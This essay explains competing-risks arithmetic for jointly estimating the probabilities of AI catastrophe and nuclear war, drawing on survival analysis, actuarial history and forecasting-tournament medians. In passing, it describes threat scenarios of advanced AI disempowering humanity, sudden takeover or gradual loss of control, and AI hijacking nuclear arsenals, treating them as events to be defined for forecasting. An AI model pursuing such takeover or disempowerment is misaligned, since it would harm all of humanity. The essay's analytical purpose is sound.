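# Competing risks: estimating the chances of AI catastrophe and nuclear war together

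## Why one catastrophe changes the chance of another

Two risks compete if one of them, once it happens, prevents the other or changes its probability. A patient who dies of a heart attack cannot later die of cancer, so the chance of dying of cancer depends partly on the state of the patient's heart. AI catastrophe and nuclear war are related in a similar way. Here, AI catastrophe means that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, and nuclear war means an exchange of nuclear weapons between states, which civilisation may survive.

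An AI catastrophe would prevent later nuclear wars. If it happened in 2045, no human states would be able to fight one another in 2060, so the count excludes any nuclear war that would have started after 2045. A nuclear war usually wouldn't rule out a later AI catastrophe, but it could change the chance of one. It might destroy the chip factories, power supplies and research groups that AI development needs, and so delay advanced AI by years or decades. It might also change how carefully the survivors build it.

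Suppose one group of forecasters publishes a probability of nuclear war in the next fifty years, and another publishes a probability of AI catastrophe over the same period. Adding the two probabilities double-counts futures in which both events would have happened. Comparing them can mislead if the nuclear forecasters assumed that states would carry on much as they do now, while the AI forecasters assumed that advanced AI would arrive partway through the period. In that case, the event with the higher published probability may not be the more likely one.

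An example from an online forum discussion of extinction risks shows how far wrong adding probabilities can go. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a biological catastrophe ends humanity before 2030 and, if it does not, a 90% chance that AI does so between 2030 and 2050. Adding these gives 180%, but a probability cannot exceed 100%. Out of 100 possible futures, biology ends 90 before 2030, and AI ends nine of the remaining ten. The total risk is therefore 99%, of which biology contributes 90 percentage points and AI only 9, although people alive at the start of either period face the same danger. If the order of the two periods were reversed, the shares would be too. The 9% figure correctly gives the chance that AI ends humanity by 2050, but it greatly understates how dangerous AI is.

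### From smallpox to competing risks

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli worked out this kind of arithmetic in 1760, during a public dispute over inoculation, which meant deliberately infecting people with material from a smallpox pustule. Most had a mild illness and were then immune for life, but a few died. Bernoulli wanted to know what a population would gain if nobody died of smallpox. He could not work this out from the number of smallpox deaths alone, because a child saved from smallpox could still die of something else.

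The calculation is easy to follow in Bernoulli and Blower (2004), *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox*, a translation of the original paper with a modern commentary. Bernoulli assumed that smallpox each year infects one in eight of the people who have not yet had it, and kills one in eight of those it infects, whatever their age. He used these assumptions to split each year's deaths in a life table by the astronomer Edmund Halley into smallpox deaths and all others. Of 1,300 newborns, 1,000 reach their first birthday, and smallpox accounts for about 17 of the deaths. Without smallpox, 1,017 would reach it. In the second year other diseases kill 133 of the 1,000, so they would kill about 135 of the 1,017, leaving 882 children alive at age two instead of 855. Repeating these steps for every later year gives a life expectancy at birth of 29 years 9 months without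 smallpox, compared with 26 years 7 months with it.

In Bernoulli's tables, smallpox has killed about 98 of the 1,300 by the age of 24. Without smallpox, only about 80 more people would be alive at that age, because other diseases would have killed the remaining 18 or 19. So the count of smallpox deaths overstates how many lives abolishing smallpox would save. Deaths from other diseases would also rise, even though none of those diseases had become more dangerous.

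According to *Smallpox and the double decrement table* (2012), Bernoulli produced the first double-decrement life table. Actuaries call any way of leaving a group a "decrement", and a double-decrement table has separate columns for two of them. The mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert attacked the work in November of the year Bernoulli presented it. Dietz and Heesterbeek explain in *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (2002) that d'Alembert also devised an alternative method, which works for non-infectious diseases too. Part of the disagreement was about decisions more than arithmetic. According to Seal's *Multiple decrements or competing risks* (1977), d'Alembert thought life expectancy was the wrong measure for comparing the immediate risk of dying from inoculation, then put at about 1 in 300, with the distant risk of dying of smallpox.

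Pension funds took up the subject next. In the mid-nineteenth century, German railway funds had to estimate how many workers would die and how many would become permanently unable to work. Their early actuaries multiplied the chance of escaping death by the chance of escaping disablement, until a critic named Wittstein objected in 1862 that the two were not independent. From 1875 the actuary Karup tried to estimate "independent" probabilities, such as the chance that a worker would become disabled if death could not come first. Seal describes the furore that followed, in which one opponent called Karup a "conceited humbug". Another argued that eliminating one cause of exit would change the rest, which is still a problem today. The name "competing risks" came much later, in a 1950 textbook by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

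Modern actuarial tables still have the same form. One multiple decrement table for critical illness insurance follows 100,000 customers from the age of 40. In the first year 51 die, 44 are diagnosed with a critical illness, and 4,784 surrender their policies, leaving 95,121. By the age of 50 only 62,613 are left, and 551 have died while insured. If death were the only way to leave, the same yearly death rates would produce roughly 700 deaths. The insurer should budget for 551 deaths, but that figure understates the risk of dying in those ten years by about a fifth.

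### Hazard, survival and cumulative incidence

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, puts all this into a few formulas. Lim, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality*, set out the standard definitions. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that nothing has ruled it out so far. If T is the time of the event, the hazard at time t is

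h(t) = the limit of P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, as the interval Δ shrinks towards zero.

The vertical bar means "given that", so a hazard of 1% a year applies only to the futures still running at the start of that year. Because fewer futures remain each year, the hazard ends 39% of them over 50 years, not 50%.

Let h₁(t) be the hazard of nuclear war and h₂(t) the hazard of AI catastrophe. Each is a cause-specific hazard, meaning the hazard of one particular event while the competing event is also possible. Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, liken cause-specific hazards to momentary forces that draw a patient out of the starting state towards one outcome or another. The total hazard is h₁(t) + h₂(t), because the chance of both events happening in a sufficiently short interval is negligible. Adding probabilities over decades in the same way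 can lead to errors.

Let H₁(t) and H₂(t) be the cumulative hazards, meaning each hazard summed over all the moments from now (time 0) until t. The survival function S(t), the probability that neither event has happened by time t, is then

S(t) = exp(−(H₁(t) + H₂(t))).

Here exp is the exponential function. It appears because getting through a long period means getting through many short intervals in a row, and the chances of getting through each one multiply. Seal traces the formula to the French mathematician Cournot in 1843.

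The cumulative incidence is the probability that an event happens by a given date in a world where competing events can come first. For nuclear war it is

F₁(t) = ∫ h₁(u) S(u) du, taken from u = 0 to u = t.

The variable u runs over every moment between now and t. At each moment, S(u) is the probability that neither event has happened yet, and h₁(u) du is the chance that nuclear war begins in the next instant, given that neither has. Their product is the probability that nuclear war comes first and begins at that moment, and the integral adds up these products. Replacing h₁ with h₂ gives F₂(t), the probability that an AI catastrophe comes first. By time t, either nuclear war has come first, an AI catastrophe has come first, or neither has happened, so F₁(t) + F₂(t) + S(t) = 1. An AI catastrophe can still follow a nuclear war, but F₂ leaves out those cases. In the forum example, S falls from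 1 to 0.1 by 2030, and AI's share is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percentage points.

In the second formula, S(u) contains both hazards, so the risk of AI catastrophe affects the probability of nuclear war even if AI has no effect on the causes of nuclear war. The formula does not require the two risks to be independent, as long as h₁ and h₂ are the hazards in a world where both events can happen.

The running example in this section assumes a constant hazard of 0.5% a year for nuclear war and 1% a year for AI catastrophe, over 50 years. Nobody has measured either rate, and both are used only to illustrate the arithmetic. With constant hazards, the integral for one event equals the probability that either event has happened, multiplied by that event's share of the total hazard. Koller and colleagues also use this solution.

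| After 50 years | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither event has happened | exp(−0.75) | 47.2% |
| Nuclear war has come first | 1/3 × 52.8% | 17.6% |
| AI catastrophe has come first | 2/3 × 52.8% | 35.2% |

Forecasters who considered each hazard alone would put the chance of nuclear war at 22.1%, from a hazard of 0.5% a year, and the chance of AI catastrophe at 39.3%, from 1% a year. These sum to 61.5%, but the chance that at least one of the events happens is 52.8%. Accounting for AI catastrophe lowers the nuclear figure from 22.1% to 17.6%, because in 4.5% of futures an AI catastrophe comes first and prevents a war that would otherwise have happened. Such a correction never raises a cause's figure, whatever hazards are chosen. *Building Mult-Decrement Tables from Associated Single Life Functions*, a set of actuarial course notes, gives a short proof. The probability of surviving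 all the causes can never exceed the probability of surviving one of them alone, so weighting a cause's hazard by the first probability instead of the second gives a smaller or equal total.

Lowering one hazard therefore raises the cumulative incidence of the other event. Koller and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary drug trial, in which patients on placebo have a hazard of 1 for the disease and 0.5 for death from all other causes. In the long run, other causes kill a third of them. A treatment that halves the first hazard and leaves the second unchanged raises that share to a half. The share rises because more patients live long enough to die of something else, not because the treatment harms anyone. In the running example, halving the hazard of AI catastrophe raises the probability of nuclear war within 50 years from 17.6% to 19.7%. This is no argument against halving it, but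 it matters when people set priorities by comparing such cumulative probabilities.

Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in 8,254 people with diabetes in Saskatchewan, Canada, of whom 200 developed kidney failure and 1,482 died without it. People diagnosed after the age of 60 had a cause-specific hazard of kidney failure about 1.4 times that of people diagnosed before 40, a difference that could easily be chance. But on a measure tied directly to cumulative incidence, the older group's level was about half that of the younger group. The older patients' kidneys were no safer, but their hazard of dying without kidney failure was ten times as high, so they usually died before kidney failure could develop. A forecaster who thinks AI catastrophe is likely and soon may give nuclear war a low probability for the same reason.

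Medical researchers often mishandle competing risks. Koller and colleagues checked 50 studies in leading clinical journals, all on groups of patients prone to such risks, and found at least one error of this kind in 35. The most common was to treat patients who had died of something else as if researchers had only lost track of them and they might still have the event under study. This inflates the event's estimated probability, and Lim and colleagues note that the bias is especially large when the competing hazard is large. A forecaster makes the same mistake by setting AI aside to focus on nuclear war and then presenting the result as the chance that a nuclear war will happen.

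The formulas used in medicine also apply to humanity as a whole, as Sandberg (2017) showed in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* by using them to model human extinction under a constant yearly risk. Lim's group could estimate hazards from thousands of patients, but we can't observe thousands of civilisations, so the hazards for humanity remain judgements.

### State risk and step risk

A constant hazard describes some dangers better than others. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a now-standard distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and builds up with the time spent in it. A step risk, which some writers call a transition risk, comes from passing from one condition to another. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as a typical state risk. Unless someone learns to deflect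 them, an impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk does not necessarily grow with time. Whether it helps to take the step later or more slowly depends on what people do with the time.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, classes nuclear war as a state risk, like asteroid impacts. As long as countries keep nuclear arsenals ready for use, every year brings some chance that a crisis gets out of hand or a warning system fails. Even if the chance in any one year is small, the total can become large. At the running example's rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of a nuclear war is 9.5% over 20 years and 18.1% over 40.

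McAleese, by contrast, describes the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, as a single spike of risk. If the first such systems have goals that conflict with human survival and their makers cannot control them, the catastrophe comes during or soon after the transition. If the transition goes well, the systems pose no further threat of this kind and may be able to remove other dangers, including nuclear war. In either case, the cumulative risk from superintelligence stops rising. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient faces a small risk of death every day, and those risks accumulate. Surgery concentrates a much larger risk in a few hours, but gives the patient many more years of life if it succeeds.

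A state risk has a low hazard for a long time, while a step risk has a high hazard for a short time. If the date of the step were known, h₂ would be zero until then, jump, and drop back. Nobody knows the date, and averaging over the possible dates spreads the hazard across many years. This is why a yearly hazard for AI catastrophe can make sense, though it only partly resembles the hazard of a state risk. Suppose superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived yet, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe when it does. The hazard of AI catastrophe starts at 5% × 20%, or 1% a year, as in the running example. It then falls, because in a growing share of the surviving futures superintelligence has already arrived safely and the danger is over. Leaving nuclear war aside, the probability of AI catastrophe is about 18% after 50 years and can never rise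 above 20%. If the hazard stayed at 1% a year, the probability would be 39% after 50 years and would keep rising. A constant AI hazard is therefore useful for showing how the formulas work, but a serious estimate needs a range of arrival dates and a separate probability that the arrival goes badly.

The line between the two categories is not sharp either. Bostrom grants that there may be no single launch, only a long series of advances and deployments, but he expects the main trade-offs to remain. The longer the series lasts, the more the risk from AI resembles a state risk, and the more time there is for a nuclear war to break out before the series ends.

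## Deciding which probability is being asked for

The phrase "the probability of nuclear war by 2076" has at least four meanings, because it doesn't specify how to treat futures in which an AI catastrophe comes first. A forecaster can count them as futures without a nuclear war, exclude them, suppose that the AI catastrophe was prevented, or estimate the chance that either event happens. With the running example's illustrative hazards of 0.5% a year for nuclear war and 1% a year for AI catastrophe, these meanings give probabilities from 17.6% to 52.8% for the 50 years from 2026.

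| Probability | Question | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative incidence | Will there be a nuclear war by 2076, given that an AI catastrophe may come first? | 17.6% |
| Net probability | Would there be a nuclear war by 2076 if something removed the risk of AI catastrophe? | 22.1% |
| Conditional probability | If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2076, how likely is it that a nuclear war has? | 22.1% or 27.1%, depending on what a war does to AI |
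| Either event | Will there be a nuclear war, an AI catastrophe or both by 2076? | 52.8% |

A government deciding how much food to store against a nuclear winter needs the cumulative incidence of nuclear war. The stores would be useless after an AI catastrophe, so futures in which the AI catastrophe comes first should count as futures without a war.

The 17.6% covers every nuclear war before 2076, since none can follow an AI catastrophe. The chance that an AI catastrophe comes first is 35.2%, but one could also follow a nuclear war. If a war leaves the AI hazard unchanged, that happens in another 4.2% of futures, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2076, with or without an earlier war, is 39.3%. Statisticians call these "semi-competing risks" because only one of the two events prevents the other.

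If the chance of a nuclear war is 17.6%, the chance of no nuclear war is 82.4%, which includes a 35.2% chance that an AI catastrophe comes first. The chance of avoiding both is therefore only 47.2%. It is easy to misread the 82.4% as the chance that humanity gets through safely, and *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns of the same mistake in medicine, where the patients who escape one event include some who have already suffered another.

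The net probability is suited to comparing how dangerous two things are, because it does not shrink when the other danger is large. For nuclear war it is 1 − exp(−0.005 × 50), or 22.1%, and for AI catastrophe it is 1 − exp(−0.01 × 50), or 39.3%. Each figure assumes the other event cannot happen, so their sum exceeds the chance that at least one happens. Over 50 years the excess is 8.7 percentage points, and over 100 years the sum would reach 102.6%. *Timing of First Alzheimer's Neuroimaging* (2026) points out the same fault in estimates of when people have a first follow-up brain scan and when they die without one.

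The probability that at least one of the two events happens can be estimated without deciding which came first or what would have happened otherwise. Its weakness is that it groups a war that civilisation survives with the permanent end of human control.

### When the condition lies in the future

People often say "assuming no AI catastrophe" without noticing that the phrase can refer to either the net or the conditional probability. The net probability is the chance of nuclear war in a world changed so that an AI catastrophe cannot happen, while the conditional probability is the chance of nuclear war in the world as it is, counting only the futures in which no AI catastrophe occurs. The two are equal if the events are independent and a nuclear war has no effect on the AI hazard. Otherwise they can differ considerably.

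Of 10,000 possible futures with the hazards of the running example, 6,065 reach 2076 without an AI catastrophe if war leaves the AI hazard unchanged. Of these, 1,342 (22.1%) have had a nuclear war. If a nuclear war instead rules out AI catastrophe for good, perhaps because the survivors never rebuild the necessary industry, then the 417 futures in which an AI catastrophe would have followed a war also reach 2076 without one. This raises the share that have had a war to 1,759 out of 6,482, or 27.1%.

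If a war halves the AI hazard, the conditional probability is 24.5%. If a war doubles the hazard because frightened survivors build AI carelessly, it is 18.1%. The hazard of nuclear war is 0.5% a year in all these cases, but the conditional probability changes because it also depends on what happens after a war.

For this reason, some statisticians distrust such quantities. *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models* (Andersen and Keiding) cautions that a quantity can be mathematically well defined and still mean little in practice. *Analysis of multistate data with realistic rate models and multiple time scales* (Carstensen, 2018) calls the rule "do not condition on the future" indisputable. Someone asking in 2030 how likely a nuclear war is cannot know whether the world will reach 2076 without an AI catastrophe.

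Cabarrou, Dalenc and colleagues (2018) are more favourable to the conditional probability in *Focus on an infrequently used quantity in the context of competing risks*. They find it informative when the competing event is common, as it is in some cancer studies, provided that readers see the cumulative incidence next to it. In such studies only the first event counts, so the calculation is F₁ / (1 − F₂), where F₁ and F₂ are the chances that each event comes first. In the running example this is 17.6 / (100 − 35.2), or 27.1%. This figure is also correct when an AI catastrophe can follow a war, as long as the condition is only that no AI catastrophe came first.

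### Total and direct effects

Someone choosing a policy needs a difference between two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, show that competing events give this difference two meanings. Let a = 1 stand for adopting the policy and a = 0 for not adopting it, and let Yᵃ equal 1 if the event of interest happens by the chosen date under that choice. The total effect is

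P(Yᵃ⁼¹ = 1) − P(Yᵃ⁼⁰ = 1).

The total effect of a policy is the difference between the cumulative incidence with the policy and without it, including any effect the policy has by making the competing event more or less likely. The direct effect is the difference between the two net probabilities, with and without the policy, in a world where something also prevents the competing event throughout.

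Young and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical prostate cancer drug that instantly kills every patient by stopping the heart. Nobody taking it would die of prostate cancer, so its total effect on prostate cancer deaths would be protective.

They then reanalysed a real trial with a milder version of the problem. Of 125 men on high-dose oestrogen, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of 127 on placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes, so 89 men died in each group. Over five years, the drug's estimated total effect was to lower the risk of death from prostate cancer by 6 or 7 percentage points, depending on the method, and to raise the risk of death from other causes by 8 to 12 points. The estimated direct effect on prostate cancer deaths was a reduction of only 1 to 3 points. All the margins of error included no effect, but the pattern suggests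 that part of the apparent benefit came from men dying of something else first.

A reckless AI programme could appear to protect the world from nuclear war in the same way. If it doubled the AI hazard to 2% a year and left the nuclear hazard unchanged, the cumulative incidence of nuclear war would fall from 17.6% to 14.3%, even though the direct effect on nuclear war would be zero. The chance of at least one of the two events would rise from 52.8% to 71.3%. Anyone who reports a policy's effect on nuclear war should therefore also report its effect on AI catastrophe.

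Even for a policy that acts only on nuclear war, an organisation raising money could truthfully advertise any of three reductions in risk. Halving the nuclear hazard lowers the cumulative incidence of nuclear war by 8.3 percentage points, the net probability by 10.4 points and the probability of either event by 6.3 points. The last reduction is the smallest because in some of the futures where the policy prevents a war, an AI catastrophe happens instead.

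Total and direct effects can also point in opposite directions. *Considering Questions Before Methods in Dementia Research With Competing Events* (Rojas-Saunero, Young and colleagues, 2023) estimates the effect of quitting smoking on dementia among people in Rotterdam who were 55 to 70 when they joined the study. Dementia resembles nuclear war here because it does not prevent a later death, whereas death prevents later dementia. The total effect of quitting was an estimated 2.1-percentage-point increase in the 20-year risk of dementia. The direct effect, which assumes that death is somehow prevented, was an estimated 2.7-point decrease. These are different effects, so neither number is a biased version of the other. Neither estimate clearly differs from zero, but a plausible reason for the difference between them is that people who quit live longer and so have more time to develop dementia.

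Specialists disagree about whether comparing hazards avoids this choice. Koller and colleagues think cause-specific hazards are the natural measure for questions about causes. Young and colleagues reply that a difference in hazards is not generally a causal effect, because a hazard describes only those who have survived so far, and the treatment may have affected who survived. Suppose a treaty prevents AI catastrophes mainly in futures with reckless governments. More of those futures then survive to 2050. Reckless governments are also more likely to fight a nuclear war, so the average nuclear hazard in 2050 is higher with the treaty than without it, even though the treaty has not made any government more warlike. For a policy decision, it is safer to compare probabilities over the whole period.

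### What a world without AI catastrophe would contain

Net probabilities and direct effects both require someone to specify how the competing event was removed. Koller and colleagues give the example of a world without deaths from lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy prevented those deaths, the rates of other deaths would stay much the same. If everyone stopped smoking, deaths from heart disease would fall as well. The answer to "how long would people live without lung cancer?" therefore depends on which world the questioner meant, and real-world data cannot show that.

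"A world without AI catastrophe" is at least as vague. Developers might build advanced AI that turns out to be safe, nobody might ever build it, or it might arrive too late to have much effect before 2076. These worlds could have very different nuclear hazards. Safe AI might help states verify treaties and settle disputes, or it might unsettle deterrence. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) argues that AI could make nuclear war more likely without directly controlling the weapons. An AI system can therefore be safe in the sense that it never turns on humanity and still raise the risk of nuclear war.

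To illustrate how much this matters, suppose the nuclear hazard is a hypothetical 0.5% a year until advanced AI arrives safely, and then either falls to 0.1% or rises to 1%.

| World without AI catastrophe | Nuclear hazard falls to 0.1% | Nuclear hazard rises to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI arrives in 2046 | 12.2% | 33.0% |
| Safe AI arrives in 2066 | 18.9% | 25.9% |
| No advanced AI before 2076 | 22.1% | 22.1% |

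All of these are net probabilities of nuclear war by 2076. The 22.1% in the running example is the right one only if the nuclear hazard stays at 0.5% a year, as it might in a world without advanced AI.

It may be impossible to remove one risk without changing the other. *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (2013) repeats an old objection from medical statistics, that two diseases may share a biological pathway, so that no treatment could eliminate only one of them. Similarly, whatever prevented an AI catastrophe, such as a lasting agreement between the great powers, could also make nuclear war less likely. In that case, the nuclear hazard observed while both risks exist would not apply in a world without the AI risk.

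Several statisticians would drop this kind of question. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2026), in *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics*, argue that a world in which nobody dies of anything except prostate cancer is usually inconceivable and of no use to a doctor. The objection has less force here because AI catastrophe, unlike death, may never happen, and in the running example it does not happen in most futures. But there are many possible worlds without an AI catastrophe, and a forecaster has to choose one.

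Kawahara and colleagues prefer to ask about a modified treatment. A future drug might keep oestrogen's effect on the tumour but not its effect on the heart, and its benefit would be one that occurs in the ordinary world, where people die of many things. They call this benefit a separable direct effect.

The same approach could work for policy. Imagine a ban on exporting AI chips that slows AI development and so lowers the AI hazard from 1% to 0.8% a year, but also makes the great powers more hostile to each other and so raises the nuclear hazard from 0.5% to 0.6%. The cumulative incidence of nuclear war rises by 4.0 points, from 17.6% to 21.6%. If diplomats could keep the ban but avoid the added hostility, the incidence would still rise by 0.8 points, because fewer AI catastrophes would happen first. The hostility accounts for the other 3.2 points. This split assumes that hostility has no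 effect on the AI hazard, which is doubtful, since hostile states may race each other to build AI. Still, governments could try for a ban without the hostility, whereas no one could simply remove the risk of AI catastrophe.

### Fixing the events before the arithmetic

The formulas work with any definition of the two events, so the results won't show whether two forecasters used different ones. The events therefore have to be defined first, starting with severity. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 169 forecasters separately about a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people, about nuclear catastrophe and about human extinction through nuclear weapons. The probabilities of such events can differ widely. If one nuclear war in ten killed more than 10% of humanity, the cumulative incidence in the running example would drop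 from 17.6% for any nuclear war to about 2% for a nuclear catastrophe. The conditional probability also needs different assumptions depending on severity, because a war that killed everyone would rule out a later AI catastrophe, while a brief exchange would not.

The horizon needs a start date and an end date. From the end of 2026, "this century" means 74 years, and the cumulative incidence of nuclear war over that period is 22.3%. Two forecasters who report 22% could seem to agree when one means the cumulative incidence by 2100 and the other means the net probability by 2076. An event defined by a death threshold also needs a rule for dating it. For example, a war that begins in December 2075, within the 50-year period, might cause most of its deaths through famine in 2077, after the period ends.

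AI catastrophe is harder to define. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people have now seen odds of 10%, 20% or more for "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A figure of 20% alone could refer to extinction or to a permanent loss of control, and could cover a decade or all of the future. Even specialists find precise wording difficult. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, Jhrosenberg recalls struggling to write satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and even more for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

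A competing-risks estimate needs a definition of AI catastrophe that settles whether nuclear war between human states is still possible afterwards. The philosopher Vredenburgh discusses a distinction between decisive AI risks, which are abrupt events, and accumulative ones, which build up over time. The nuclear hazard drops to zero on the date of a sudden takeover, but a gradual loss of control has no obvious date, and human governments might still have working arsenals for years while losing influence over everything else. A forecaster can handle this by dating the catastrophe from the moment when human states can no longer fight one another. Disasters that never reach that point, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills millions, then count as weaker AI disasters. They may change the hazard of nuclear war, but they are not competing risks because they do not rule it out.

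### When AI starts the war

Some nuclear wars could satisfy both definitions. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* quotes a statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers, that names nuclear war as a separate risk alongside extinction from AI. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes a RAND report that examines nuclear war as one of three ways AI could contribute to extinction. If an AI system sets off a nuclear war that kills everyone, the war is a route to AI catastrophe rather than a competing event that prevents it.

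Suppose that a tenth of the AI hazard in the running example, or 0.1% a year, comes from this route. If the AI forecasters and the nuclear forecasters both include it, the total hazard becomes 1.6% a year instead of 1.5%, and the probability of either event becomes 55.1%. If each group leaves it for the other to count, that probability becomes 50.3%. If only the nuclear forecasters include it, the probability of either event is correct at 52.8%, but the nuclear figure rises from 17.6% to 21.1% even though the danger hasn't changed.

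One workable rule is to classify an AI-started war by how it ends. If it kills or permanently disempowers humanity, it counts as an AI catastrophe. If civilisation survives under human control, it counts as a nuclear war, with a note that AI caused it. Forecasters still need to define "AI-started". Suppose a president orders a launch because an AI warning system mistook a flock of birds for missiles. The war is AI-started if the test is whether the launch would have happened without the AI system, but not if the test is whether an AI system made the decision. Either test works if the AI forecasters and the nuclear forecasters use the same one.

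### A template for stating an estimate

An estimate that settles all these points fits in a short paragraph. The words in italics are the ones to replace.

> Between *start date* and *end date*, the probability of *event, with its severity and the rule for dating it* is *figure*. *Competing event, with its definition* *cannot happen, because of a stated change to the world / has not happened by the end date / may come first, in which case the event does not happen*. A nuclear war that AI starts counts as *one event or the other, by a stated test*. After a nuclear war, the hazard of AI catastrophe *stays the same / changes by a stated amount / is zero / does not affect this figure*. The estimate is based on *hazards, with their source*.

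For the cumulative incidence in the running example, the paragraph becomes:

> The probability of at least one exchange of nuclear weapons between states from the end of 2026 to the end of 2076 is 17.6%, assuming constant hazards of 0.5% a year for nuclear war and 1% a year for AI catastrophe, both chosen for illustration. An exchange counts whatever its death toll and is dated by its first detonation. An AI catastrophe, in which advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, may happen first, and the estimate assumes that no nuclear war follows it. A nuclear war that an AI system decides to start counts as an AI catastrophe if it permanently ends human control, and as a nuclear war otherwise. The estimate does not depend on how a nuclear war would affect the later AI hazard.

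To give the net probability instead, the forecaster changes the figure to 22.1% and replaces the second sentence with "The hazard of nuclear war stays at 0.5% a year, and an AI catastrophe cannot happen because nobody builds advanced AI before 2077."

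## Reading published forecasts

Four sources of published figures on the two risks are easy to find: a 2022 forecasting tournament, a 2024 survey of nuclear specialists, questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, and a table in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Most of their figures are closest to cumulative incidences, but they cover different events over different periods, so a reader can't simply combine a nuclear figure from one source with an AI figure from another.

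### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts in various fields. Participants made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for the long-range questions each participant also predicted the others' answers, and the institute rewarded those who came closest.

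The main questions were about the chance that a given cause would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The AI figures and the superforecasters' totals come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. All figures are medians, so half of each group gave a higher number and half a lower one.

| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
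| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

For any cause by 2100, the median domain expert gave 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Converted to yearly hazards, the nuclear medians look like a state risk and the AI medians look like a step risk. The nuclear experts' figures imply about 0.12% a year until 2050 and 0.10% a year after that. The AI experts' figures imply 0.04% a year until 2030, 0.24% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.15% a year in the second half of the century. One would expect a hazard that rises and then falls from people who foresee a dangerous transition but are unsure of its date.

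The nuclear question referred to "incidents involving nuclear weapons" because the institute wanted to include terrorist attacks and avoid arguments about what counts as a war. The weapons had to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. The rules used a "but-for" test, which required that the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before. Deaths from famine in a nuclear winter would count, and so would deaths in a massacre by an AI system whose only means of killing was a hijacked nuclear arsenal. If the AI system also released a virus that would have killed just as many people on its own, the deaths would not count as nuclear.

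Some forecasters probably counted scenarios where AI hijacks a nuclear arsenal under AI as well as under nuclear war. Hadshar quotes several teams that listed nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill a tenth of humanity. One team imagined a military computer virus that learns to improve itself and starts a nuclear war to prove what it can do. Adding the nuclear and AI medians therefore counts some scenarios twice, though nobody knows how many.

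The rules for the nuclear question did not cover the case where an AI catastrophe comes first. Read literally, they count that case as no nuclear catastrophe, so the answer is a cumulative incidence. But a forecaster who ignored AI and imagined a century of ordinary geopolitics would have given something closer to a net probability, so the medians may well mix both kinds of estimate.

The AI question also doesn't match the definition of AI catastrophe used here. It would include an AI-designed pandemic that killed 15% of humanity, even though the surviving states could still fight a nuclear war, and would leave out a permanent loss of human control without mass deaths. The tournament's extinction question, which set the limit at 5,000 survivors, does describe an event that rules out later wars between states. The median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and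 0.38% among superforecasters.

### Medians that do not add up

It is a coincidence that the experts' 8% for nuclear weapons and 12% for AI add up to exactly their 20% for all causes, so the match doesn't mean they left no room for pandemics. Thirteen nuclear experts produced the 8%, thirty AI experts produced the 12%, and domain experts as a whole produced the 20%. The choice of experts matters little for the nuclear figure, because the 45 experts from other fields also gave a median of 8%. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons, AI, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts add up to about 8%, less than the 9.05% they gave when asked about all causes together.

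The median forecast for the total risk can exceed the sum of the medians for each cause, even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose Ann puts nuclear catastrophe at 1% and AI catastrophe at 10%, Ben puts them at 10% and 1%, and Cara puts both at 1%. Ignoring overlaps, their totals are 11%, 11% and 2%. The median is 1% for each cause but 11% for the total. Other patterns of disagreement make the sum of the medians exceed the median total.

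Means don't have this problem. In the example, they are 4% for each cause and 8% for the total. But a few extreme answers can dominate a mean, and the tournament had many. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted the extinction forecasts into yearly risks and left out answers of exactly zero. The mean was about nine times the median for AI and about sixteen times the median for nuclear weapons. The AI forecast at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the one at the 5th.

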